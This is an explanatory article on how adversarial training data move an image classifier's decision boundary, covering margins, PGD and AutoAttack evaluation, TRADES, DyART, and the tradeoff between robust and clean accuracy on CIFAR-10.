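# Moving a classifier's decision boundary with targeted training data: robustness and clean accuracy

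## Decision boundaries, margins and two kinds of accuracy

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph. It divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and the surface where regions meet is its decision boundary. The training data shape this boundary, so adding training points can move it, within limits. People want to move it because a neural network's boundary tends to lie so close to ordinary inputs that a change too small for a person to notice carries an input across. Training points chosen to push the boundary away can do so, but the classifier then usually makes more mistakes on inputs that nobody has tampered with.

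Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images created by Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton. The images are 32 by 32 pixels and belong to ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, and 10,000 of them are reserved for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same format but 100 classes, with 600 images in each. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, and it classified 95.2% of the test images correctly. When an attacker could shift every pixel value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, its accuracy fell to 0.8%, below the 10% that a program would score by giving every image the same label.

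### Scores, boundary and margin

A neural-network classifier computes one number for each class, a score or logit, and picks the class with the highest. Write $z^c(x)$ for the score of class $c$ at input $x$. For an input whose correct class is $y$, the logit margin is the correct score minus the best of the others:

$$\phi(x) = z^y(x) - \max_{c \neq y} z^c(x)$$

It is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two classes tie, so on the edge of the region for class $y$ the logit margin is zero. The margin of a correctly classified point, in the definition that Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, use, is the distance from that point to the nearest point of the boundary:

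$$R(x) = \min_{x'} \|x' - x\|_p \quad \text{such that} \quad \phi(x') = 0$$

The subscript $p$ specifies the distance measure. With $p = 2$, this is ordinary straight-line distance. With $p = \infty$, the more common choice for images, it is the largest change to any single pixel value.

The two margins have similar names and measure different things, one a gap between outputs and the other a distance between inputs. They can easily disagree. Multiply all of a network's scores by ten and every decision stays the same, so the boundary has not moved and no margin has changed, yet every logit margin is ten times larger. That much would be harmless if one only wanted to rank points from exposed to safe. The more serious trouble is that scores change faster around some inputs than around others. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, derived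 an approximation that makes this plain. For a rival class $c$, the distance to the boundary is roughly

$$R(x) \approx \frac{z^y(x) - z^c(x)}{\|\nabla_x z^y(x) - \nabla_x z^c(x)\|_q}$$

which is the score gap divided by how steeply the gap changes as the input moves. (The $q$ denotes the norm that pairs with $p$; for $p = \infty$ one adds up the absolute values of the gradient difference.) Take pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. A point with a logit margin of 4 and a slope of 200 lies about 0.02 from the boundary. A point with a logit margin of 2 and a slope of 40 lies about 0.05 away. By its scores the first looks safer, and it is the more exposed of the two.

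This matters in practice because computing the exact margin of a deep network takes too much computation, while the logit margin takes a single pass through the network. Several training methods therefore use the logit margin as a substitute, which Xu and colleagues criticise. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested the substitute on a range of networks that others had already trained for robustness. They estimated the margin of all 10,000 test images with an attack that searches for the nearest boundary point, then compared the ranking with the one given by the logit margins. The two rankings agreed well for most of the networks, with correlations of up to 0.86. The exceptions were two CIFAR-10 networks trained with methods designed to enlarge the margin, one of which was the method of Xu and colleagues. Two networks are weak evidence, but they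 suggest that the logit margin is least reliable as a substitute when training aims to enlarge the margin itself.

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a carefully chosen, imperceptible change to a test image could arbitrarily change a network's prediction. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different number of layers or different training data, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

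Suppose the classifier correctly puts $x$ in class $y$. An input $x'$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if the classifier puts it in another class, it is still a valid input (for an image, no pixel value is out of range), and $\|x' - x\|_p \leq \varepsilon$. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits how far the attacker can change $x$. On CIFAR images it is usually 8/255, or about 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale. The budget is a crude substitute for "too small to change what a person sees", which is much harder to define formally.

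Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right after the worst change within the budget $\varepsilon$. A test point counts towards clean accuracy if it lies on the correct side of the boundary, and towards robust accuracy if its margin is also greater than $\varepsilon$, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. In the example above, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move the point 0.02 from the boundary across it, but not the point 0.05 away.

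Measuring it is the difficulty. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, and no one can try every permitted combination of changes, so researchers run an attack, meaning a search for a change that works. The workhorse is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point within the budget, computes how the loss $L$ (the training penalty for a wrong or unsure answer) depends on each pixel value, moves every pixel value a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and brings the result back inside the budget if it has strayed out:

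$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $\Pi$ is the projection back into the allowed region. The search stops after a number of rounds, often 10 or 20. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued that other gradient-based attacks would rarely do much better than PGD. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the runs for each image ended at very similar losses.

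Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because another attack might succeed where this one failed. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found two weaknesses in PGD. Its step size is fixed, and the gradient of the loss it normally maximizes vanishes when the logits are very large, so a network can look robust for that reason alone. In one published CIFAR-10 model, the gradient was zero for nearly every pixel value until Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant. This didn't change any of the model's decisions, but it made PGD far more effective.

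Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one searches for the nearest boundary point, and one uses only the network's outputs, without gradients. They ran it on more than 50 published models. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but two, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust models, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes, and *VanillaBench* (2026) uses its results for 98 CIFAR-10 models. A robustness figure based on PGD alone may be too high, particularly for a new defence.

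### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss on the training data small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is training against that attack. For each batch of training images, the procedure runs PGD on every image against the current network, replaces the originals with the perturbed copies while keeping their labels, and makes one ordinary training step. On CIFAR-10, using seven PGD steps per image, Mądry and colleagues trained a network that reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture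 reached 95.2% clean accuracy when they trained it on unaltered images.

Adversarial training is a form of data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the training images with the original labels. Raghunathan and colleagues describe it in those terms, with the copies made "on-the-fly". Familiar kinds of augmentation imitate changes that will happen in use, such as a photograph being shifted a few pixels sideways. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) describes adversarial copies, by contrast, as inputs "unlikely to occur naturally" that expose flaws in the model's decision function. These copies have to be remade as training proceeds, because an example is adversarial only with respect to a particular boundary. After the boundary moves, the model may classify an old example correctly but have a new weak spot elsewhere.

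The quality of the search also affects robustness. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network with a large budget on examples from a single big gradient step, it fit that narrow set of examples and showed no robustness to PGD.

The best-known variant is TRADES, from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, who built it on a split of robust error into plain mistakes and correct answers too near the boundary. Its objective is

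$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\left[ L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|x' - x\|_p \leq \varepsilon} L(f(x), f(x')) \right]$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's vector of class probabilities. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalises disagreement between the network's prediction on the clean image and its prediction on the perturbed copy. The true label does not appear in the second term: the perturbed copy has as its target whatever the network currently predicts for the original, which is a soft label, a target that spreads probability over several classes. The factor $1/\lambda$ works as a dial. When Zhang and colleagues turned it from 0.1 up to 5 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

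Both methods are prone to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on the test set peaks and then falls while robust accuracy on the training set is still rising. Ordinary training on clean data mostly avoids this problem. Test performance tends to keep improving, so it is common practice to train large networks for as long as possible. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) demonstrated and named robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and fell to 48.6% by the end of training. The same happened on CIFAR-100, on ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs) and with TRADES.

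Rice and colleagues kept the version of the network from when its robust accuracy peaked during training. With that change alone, plain adversarial training matched the robust accuracy that TRADES had reported, and they concluded that early stopping could account for nearly all the recent gains from newer methods. This complicates the evaluation of new ways to place training points. If a new method avoids the late decline in robust accuracy and is compared with a baseline trained to the end, it can appear to gain eight points even if it places the boundary no better than early stopping would.

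### Position, label and weight

Anyone who adds points to move a boundary has to choose each point's location, label and weight in the loss. For every image, plain adversarial training places the point where PGD finds the highest loss within a single budget $\varepsilon$, keeps the original label and weights all points equally. TRADES also uses a single budget, but it replaces the original label with a soft one and sets the weight through $1/\lambda$. Other methods vary these choices from image to image, or add points that are not perturbed copies of any one image.

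Researchers disagree on which answers are best, most sharply over boundary samples, the training points that the network classifies correctly but with a small margin. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes two camps. One gives boundary samples more weight because it considers them critical. The other gives them less weight, or perturbs them less, to protect accuracy on unseen data. Both views are plausible. An attacker needs only a small perturbation to push a boundary sample across the boundary, so robustness is weakest there. But a perturbation that uses the full budget can also carry the sample well into the neighbouring class's region. Fitting that perturbed copy with its original label requires a large shift of the boundary, through a region that may contain genuine members of the other class.

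## How one added training point moves the boundary

The smallest case of such a shift has one input number $x$ and two classes, 0 and 1. A logistic classifier gives class 1 the probability

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(wx + b)}}$$

and picks class 1 when this exceeds one half. For a point of class 1 the logit margin is $wx + b$, so the boundary lies where that sum is zero, at $x = -b/w$. Take $w = 2$ and $b = 0$. The boundary is then at 0, and a clean point of class 1 at 0.2 lies on the correct side with a margin of 0.2.

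An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can move this point to −0.3, where the classifier gives class 1 a probability of only 0.35. Adversarial training takes the moved copy as a training point and keeps its label, 1. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. With that loss, one gradient step of size $\eta$ on a point $x'$ with label 1 changes the parameters by

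$$\Delta w = \eta\,(1 - p(x'))\,x' \qquad \Delta b = \eta\,(1 - p(x'))$$

For $x' = -0.3$ and $\eta = 0.5$, $w$ falls from 2 to 1.903 and $b$ rises from 0 to 0.323. The boundary moves to −0.323/1.903, or about −0.17, and the clean point's margin grows from 0.20 to 0.37.

The perturbed copy is useful because the factor $1 - p(x')$ is large there. This factor is the gap between 1 and the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class, and at −0.3 it is 0.65. A step on the clean point at 0.2, where the factor is 0.40, would have moved the boundary only to −0.10. A step on a class 1 point at 3, where the classifier already assigns a probability of 99.8% to the correct class, would have moved it by less than 0.001. Adding points that the classifier already classifies correctly with high confidence therefore has almost no effect on the boundary, even when there are many of them.

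The perturbed copy is still on the wrong side after the first step. A second step takes the boundary to −0.33, past the copy, and further steps would keep pushing, because the cross-entropy loss never quite reaches zero. In a real training set, members of class 0 push back, and they are also the ones that pay. A class 0 point at −0.25 had a margin of 0.25 before the first step and has 0.08 after it. A class 0 point at −0.1 is now on the wrong side. (Some methods create the opposing push on purpose, by adding helper examples beyond the adversarial one with another class's label.)

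### The speed of the boundary

A deep network's boundary is a curved surface in thousands of dimensions. There is no formula like $-b/w$ for its position, but there is one for how it moves. Xu and colleagues treat training as continuous motion, with the weights $\theta$ changing at a rate $\dot\theta$, and follow the boundary point $\hat{x}$ nearest to a given training point $x$. The boundary's speed relative to $x$ is the rate at which the margin $R(x) = \|\hat{x} - x\|_p$ changes. When this speed is positive, the boundary is moving away from $x$ and $x$ is becoming safer.

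The derivation needs two facts about $\hat{x}$. First, it stays on the boundary as the boundary moves, so its logit margin stays at zero. The change in $\phi$ caused by the movement of $\hat{x}$ and the change caused by the weights must therefore cancel:

$$\nabla_x \phi(\hat{x}) \cdot \dot{\hat{x}} + \nabla_\theta \phi(\hat{x}) \cdot \dot\theta = 0$$

Second, $\hat{x}$ is the nearest boundary point. At such a point, the direction in which the distance from $x$ grows fastest is exactly the direction in which the logit margin falls fastest. (If it weren't, one could slide along the boundary and get closer to $x$.) The gradient of the distance always has length 1 in the $q$-norm, so

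$$\nabla_{\hat{x}} \|\hat{x} - x\|_p = -\frac{\nabla_x \phi(\hat{x})}{\|\nabla_x \phi(\hat{x})\|_q}$$

The speed is this gradient multiplied by the movement $\dot{\hat{x}}$, and the first fact lets one replace the unknown movement with the known change in the weights:

$$s(x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta \phi(\hat{x}) \cdot \dot\theta}{\|\nabla_x \phi(\hat{x})\|_q}$$

For $p = \infty$, the distance has corners where its gradient does not exist, so Xu and colleagues handle that case with a separate argument. They get the same formula with $q = 1$.

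The numerator is the rate at which the weight change raises the logit margin at the old boundary point, and the denominator is the slope of the logit margin there. The same rise in the margin moves the boundary five times as far where the slope is 40 as where it is 200.

In the one-dimensional example, the nearest boundary point is 0. Changing $w$ does not affect the score there, and raising $b$ by 0.323 raises the score by 0.323. The slope is 2, so the formula predicts that the boundary moves 0.323/2, or about 0.16, while the true move is 0.17. The prediction is slightly low because the formula is exact only for infinitely small steps, and $w$ fell during this one. In thousands of dimensions, a search may find a boundary point that is only locally the nearest, and the formula then gives the speed of that part of the boundary. The true nearest point can also jump during training.

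### When one point's gain is another's loss

A step of adversarial training can move the boundary closer to some of the images it uses, although one would expect it to move the boundary away from them. Xu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with two partly trained copies of ResNet-18, a common image network of moderate size. One copy had reached 85% clean accuracy and no robustness through ordinary training, and the other had reached 75% clean and 42% robust accuracy through adversarial training. They ran one step of adversarial training on a batch of images, with a budget of 8/255, and computed the boundary's speed for each correctly classified image in the batch. Among the images with margins under 8/255, the boundary moved closer to 28.8% in the first network and 29.4% in the second. In longer runs, this share fell as training went on but never reached zero.

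These percentages count every image the boundary moves toward, however slightly, and they use the boundary's speed at a single instant. They don't measure how many images finish training with a smaller margin than they had before. Still, a step that moves the boundary closer to more than a quarter of the vulnerable images it was meant to protect is far from efficient.

The explanation is that all images share the same weights. Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, give the general rule. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of the loss on two training examples with respect to the weights. A small step of size $\eta$ on the first example changes the loss on the second by

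$$\Delta L_2 \approx -\eta\; g_1 \cdot g_2$$

A training step on one example also helps a second example if their gradients point in broadly the same direction, and harms it if they point in opposing directions. In the one-dimensional example, the perturbed copy at −0.3 with label 1 and a class 0 point at −0.25 have almost exactly opposite gradients, so a step that helps one harms the other. A real training step follows the average gradient over a batch, so the boundary can move closer to an image whose own gradient opposes that average, even though the image contributed to the step.

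How far the effect of one point reaches depends on the kind of classifier. He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, compared the change in prediction at the trained point with the change elsewhere. In a linear classifier, a step on $x'$ changes the score at another input $u$ by

$$\frac{x' \cdot u + 1}{\|x'\|^2 + 1}$$

times as much as it changes the score at $x'$ itself. Nothing in this ratio makes the effect fade with distance. In the example, the step on −0.3 changes the score at −3 by 1.74 times as much as the score at −0.3. For a simple two-layer network with random weights, He and Su found roughly the same ratio multiplied by a further factor: of the hidden units active at $x'$, the share also active at $u$. Similar inputs activate many of the same units and dissimilar inputs few, so the effect does fade.

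On two artificial data sets, the correlations between the distance separating two points and the size of the prediction change were −0.97 and −0.92 for nonlinear networks, and −0.48 and −0.14 for linear networks of the same size. *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets* (2021) reports that the larger effect on related points appears early in training, well before accuracy levels off.

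The one-dimensional example exaggerates the reach of an added point, because in a deep network the point mostly moves the boundary near it. This limits the damage to clean accuracy but doesn't remove the conflict with robustness, because the inputs near an adversarial example are likely to include members of the neighbouring class. The conflict also appears between whole loss terms. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) finds that, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the gradient of the loss on clean images and the gradient of the loss on their perturbed copies conflict more as the perturbation budget grows.

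### DyART: training on the margin itself

Xu and colleagues turned their formula into a training method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training, or DyART. Because the formula holds for any change in the weights, it also gives the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights, $\nabla_\theta R(x) = \nabla_\theta \phi(\hat{x}) / \|\nabla_x \phi(\hat{x})\|_q$. Gradient descent can then enlarge margins directly. The loss for a batch of $n$ images is

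$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(x_i, y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i h(R(x_i)) \qquad h(R) = \begin{cases} \frac{1}{\alpha}\,e^{-\alpha R} & R < r_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first sum is the ordinary loss on clean images. The second penalizes small margins, and a larger $\lambda$ here puts more emphasis on robustness.

The penalty $h$ decreases as a point's margin grows, and it is convex, so it falls most steeply where the margin is smallest. Increasing a small margin therefore lowers the total loss more than increasing a large one by the same amount. If the boundary has to move closer to some points, the loss is lower when those points have large margins. A point whose margin exceeds the cut-off $r_0$ no longer affects the loss.

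In effect, DyART trains on the nearest boundary point, whereas plain adversarial training uses the point of highest loss. DyART keeps the original label and weights the point according to the margin.

Finding the nearest boundary point takes a lot of computation because the search has to approximate the boundary with every rival class separately. DyART replaces the maximum over rival classes with a smooth approximation, which produces a "soft" boundary slightly closer to the point than the real one. The search then needs only one backward pass per round. Even so, a training step with 20 search rounds took 1,171 milliseconds, compared with 531 for adversarial training and 46 for ordinary training. DyART also has to start with some ordinary training, because a margin exists only for images that the network already classifies correctly.

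DyART reduced the conflict. In the non-robust network, the boundary moved closer to 29.2% of the images with margins under 4/255 during a step of adversarial training, and to 15.3% during a step of DyART. The effect on accuracy was smaller. The table gives Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, for a larger network (WRN-28-10) tested with AutoAttack, with $r_0 = 16/255$.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust, ε = 4/255 | Robust, ε = 8/255 | Robust, ε = 16/255 |
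|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.65 | 71.24 | 53.20 | 16.12 |
| TRADES | 82.92 | 70.68 | 54.28 | 21.59 |
| DyART, α = 0 | 85.10 | 71.67 | 54.78 | 21.55 |
| DyART, α = 3 | 85.55 | 71.73 | 54.69 | 20.79 |
| DyART, α = 8 | 86.36 | 72.29 | 53.93 | 20.08 |

With α = 3, the setting used for the main comparison, DyART gained 1.5 points of robust accuracy over adversarial training at the usual budget and lost almost no clean accuracy. It beat TRADES by 0.4 points on robust accuracy and 2.6 points on clean accuracy. The training runs used early stopping, so the gain is unlikely to come from avoiding robust overfitting. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, DyART reached 18.0% robust accuracy, compared with 16.5% for adversarial training, and had higher clean accuracy.

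The result for α = 0 fits poorly with the theory behind DyART, which gives priority to small margins. The method weights a margin $R$ in proportion to $e^{-\alpha R}$, so α = 0 treats all margins below the cut-off alike, yet robust accuracy at 8/255 barely changed. This is less surprising because α = 3 favours small margins only mildly, with weights between 1 and 0.83 for margins of at most 16/255. Raising α to 8 strengthened the priority, which increased clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy at 8/255. The benefit at that budget therefore seems to come from increasing margins directly, and much less from favouring the most vulnerable points, which other methods do far more aggressively.

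Extra data helped much more than the new objective did. When Xu and colleagues added ten million generated images, DyART reached 63.9% robust accuracy and 93.7% clean accuracy.

### Which directions the training data control

An input's margin is its distance to the decision boundary in the direction where the boundary is closest. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured this distance in many directions and studied what in the training data determines it. They concluded that the boundary stays close only along discriminative directions, those along which the training data differ by class, and is far away along the rest.

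The first experiment used artificial data in 100 dimensions, where only one direction separated the two classes and the other 99 contained random noise. A ten-layer network learned to classify these points perfectly. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the separating direction, about 12 when the search could use all 99 noise directions together, and 102 within a random three-dimensional subspace of them.

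Nobody knows the discriminative directions of real images in advance, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues split images into frequencies, from low (broad patches of light and dark) to high (fine detail). On ImageNet and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the boundary was close to the images along low frequencies and far from them along high ones. On CIFAR-10, it was about equally close along all frequencies.

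The data, rather than the architecture alone, must be responsible for most of that pattern of distances. When new networks were trained on images with their low and high frequencies swapped, the pattern largely swapped as well on MNIST and ImageNet.

In another experiment, a network trained on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed had its boundary far away along high frequencies. It still classified 89.7% of the original test images correctly, compared with 93.0% for a network trained on the original images. Training a finished network for a few more epochs (passes through the training data) on filtered images had the same effect on the boundary.

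Part of a boundary lasts only while training continues on data that require it, but it can return when those data are restored. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a network on two versions of CIFAR-10 at once. It reached 86.6% accuracy on the version with only low frequencies and 57.3% on the version with only high frequencies. They then trained it for 30 more epochs on the low-frequency images alone. Accuracy on the high-frequency images fell to 10.0%, no better than guessing, and the boundary receded along high frequencies, even though its earlier position had not harmed classification of the low-frequency images. After another 30 epochs with both versions, accuracy on the high-frequency images was back up to 59.1% and the boundary had largely returned.

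Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that when training data lie entirely in a flat subspace, the boundary can be close to the data along directions outside that subspace. This conflicts with the account of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, on which the boundary should be far away along those directions because they can't help to separate the classes. The gradient of the loss has no component outside the subspace, so training leaves that part of the first-layer weights at its random starting values. A small perturbation built from these leftover weights can flip the prediction. The more directions the data leave empty, the smaller the perturbation needs to be.

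The two results are probably compatible. Melamed and colleagues also showed that smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, make the network more robust in the empty directions. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used such a penalty (weight decay) for the image networks they trained themselves, and their artificial data had noise in every direction, so no direction was empty. If this reading is right, networks ignore useless directions when noise or a penalty shrinks the unused weights, not automatically. Adversarial copies may also help, because a copy that leaves the subspace gives the unused weights a gradient, which the clean data never did.

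### Small moves with large effects

Perturbed copies can reshape a boundary even though they differ little from the originals. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues showed how, using a data set whose two classes a network could separate in either of two ways. Along one direction the classes lay slightly apart, and a single flat cut was enough. Along another they alternated in bands 10 units apart, which required several cuts. When the offset of each class along the first direction was below 0.2, the network made almost no use of that direction and cut between the bands. Once the offset passed 0.5, the network switched abruptly to the single flat cut. Moving the training points a few tenths of a unit along the first direction was therefore enough to remove the cuts between the bands.

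They argue that adversarial training works in a similar way. On CIFAR-10, nearly all the energy of the training perturbations was in the low frequencies, yet the distance to the boundary grew most along the high frequencies. In their explanation, the perturbations mask some discriminative features, so the network stops using them and the boundary moves farther from the data. This also means that one cannot predict where the boundary will move from the direction of the perturbations alone.

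A few training points are enough to change the boundary locally. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 network with 90% test accuracy, replaced 100 randomly chosen training images with adversarial copies under the original labels, and trained it a little further. The boundary moved far away from those 100 images in the direction of the original perturbation. It changed much less near 1,000 unmodified images, and test accuracy stayed at 90%. This fits He and Su's finding that updates mostly affect nearby inputs, and it suggests that protecting every image requires adding points near every image.

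One point per image may not be enough either. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched around 100 CIFAR-10 test images for the direction with the nearest boundary, then for the nearest at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and the boundary usually stayed close in the directions between them. They conclude that adversarial examples fill large connected regions rather than isolated pockets. An added point that pushes the boundary back in one direction can therefore leave it almost as close in dozens of others, which helps to explain why adversarial training must keep generating new examples.

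Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training moved the boundary away from the inputs and made it flatter. In their measurements, the training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than the architecture or test accuracy did.

Adding training points without targeting them can make a classifier less robust. Eghbal-zadeh, Koutini and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness in Data Augmentation*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with three kinds of added images: flipped, rotated and noisy copies; blends of two training images; and images from a generative network. Each kind raised clean accuracy, but only the flipped, rotated and noisy copies also made the classifiers more robust to PGD. Used alone, the blends and the generated images made them more vulnerable in most cases. The generated images also influenced the classifier's predictions for adversarial inputs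 more than those for clean inputs.

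## Why pushing the boundary outward can lower clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually has the opposite effect to those blends and generated images. It makes the classifier more robust but less accurate on clean inputs. *VanillaBench* measures this loss of accuracy for nearly all of 186 published robust models by comparing each with an ordinarily trained model of the same or a similar architecture. For perturbations of up to 8/255, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. Only two robust models had higher clean accuracy than their counterparts, each by 0.4 points. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison reaches 93.6% clean and 75.3% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5% clean accuracy.

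Researchers have offered four main explanations for the drop in clean accuracy. Robustness and accuracy may conflict in the data themselves, the model may be too simple, the training set may be too small, or the usual definition of robust error may set the wrong goal. The differences matter to anyone who adds training points, because more data would fix a shortage of data but would not remove a conflict between robustness and accuracy.

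### Goals that conflict in the data

Zhang and colleagues write the split of robust error behind TRADES as

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

Here $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the natural error, the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the boundary error, the share that it gets right but with a margin of at most ε. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network described earlier has a natural error of 4.8% and a boundary error of 94.4%. Its adversarially trained version has a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of 41.5%. Adversarial training therefore lowered boundary error by about 53 percentage points and raised natural error by about 8.

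The identity alone doesn't prove that accuracy and robustness conflict, because both parts could be zero. Zhang and colleagues constructed an example in which they can't both be zero. Inputs are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and the two classes alternate in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but an attacker can move every input into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives every input the same label has a natural error and a robust error of 50% each, so it is less accurate but more robust.

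*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a less artificial example, with one strong feature and many weak ones. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. The strong feature equals the label with probability $p$, say 95%, and otherwise has the opposite sign. Each weak feature is a random number with variance 1 and mean $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is small. With 900 weak features and $\eta = 0.1$, a single weak feature has the right sign only 54% of the time, but their average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training will therefore rely on the average.

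An attacker with a budget of 0.2 can shift each weak feature's mean from 0.1 to −0.1. The average now points to the wrong class 99.9% of the time, while the strong feature, at +1 or −1, has hardly changed.

No cleverer classifier escapes this. Consider inputs whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features have mean −0.1. On clean data they come from class −1, where they make up 5% of the inputs. Under attack they come from class +1, where they make up 95%. A classifier can't tell the two situations apart, so whatever it gets right in one it gets wrong in the other. Each point of clean accuracy that it gives up on these inputs can gain it up to 19 points of robust accuracy. In general, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1 - \delta$ satisfies

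$$\text{robust accuracy} \leq \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both. The bound holds for every classifier, even one trained on unlimited data. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that when the classes form Gaussian clouds, outside special cases, adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy by a fixed amount, however much data there is.

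The usual objection to the stripes example and the one from Tsipras and colleagues is that their attacks change which class is the better answer, while image attacks are supposed to be too small to do that. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that if people don't notice the perturbations, then a person is a classifier that is both accurate and robust, so the conflict can't be inherent. Tsipras and colleagues had already replied to a version of this argument by noting that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use brittle features that people ignore. A robust network might then match people and still be less accurate than an ordinary network. The disagreement is about whether the last few points of accuracy on a benchmark depend on features that an attacker can reverse within the budget.

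Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found no conflict between robustness and accuracy in the standard image sets they examined, where a gap separates the images of different classes. If the gap is wider than 2ε, a boundary can run through it and stay at least ε away from every image. They proved that a classifier whose output changes slowly enough near the data can have such a boundary. They attribute the observed drop in clean accuracy to training methods, which either fail to produce such a classifier or generalize poorly. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, improved generalization in their experiments.

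This is a good argument against an unavoidable conflict, but it only addresses whether an accurate and robust classifier exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) stresses that even if one exists, it may not be possible to learn it from data. Also, even if there is a gap between the images in a data set, images outside the data set may lie in that gap.

### When a perturbation crosses the true border

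Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, argue for an upper limit of 0.578 on the budget for CIFAR-10, measured in straight-line distance with pixel values from 0 to 1. They consider a limit of 1.375 too high, even though no two images of different classes can be perturbed into the same image below it. That figure is half the distance between the two closest images of different classes.

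For each image, Kienitz and colleagues took the 3,072 nearest images of another class, one for each number in a CIFAR image, and found the weighted average of these neighbours closest to the original. A flat boundary can separate the original from its neighbours unless a perturbation moves the original onto a weighted average of them. The limit, which they call R*, is the smallest distance from any image to such an average.

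Beyond R*, the effect depends on what the blend looks like. If it still shows the original class, the boundary has to bend around it and becomes more complex. If it shows the other class or nothing recognizable, training on it with the original label adds label noise. Kienitz and colleagues inspected the CIFAR-10 blends closer than 1.375 and found that most were strongly blurred, with no clear object.

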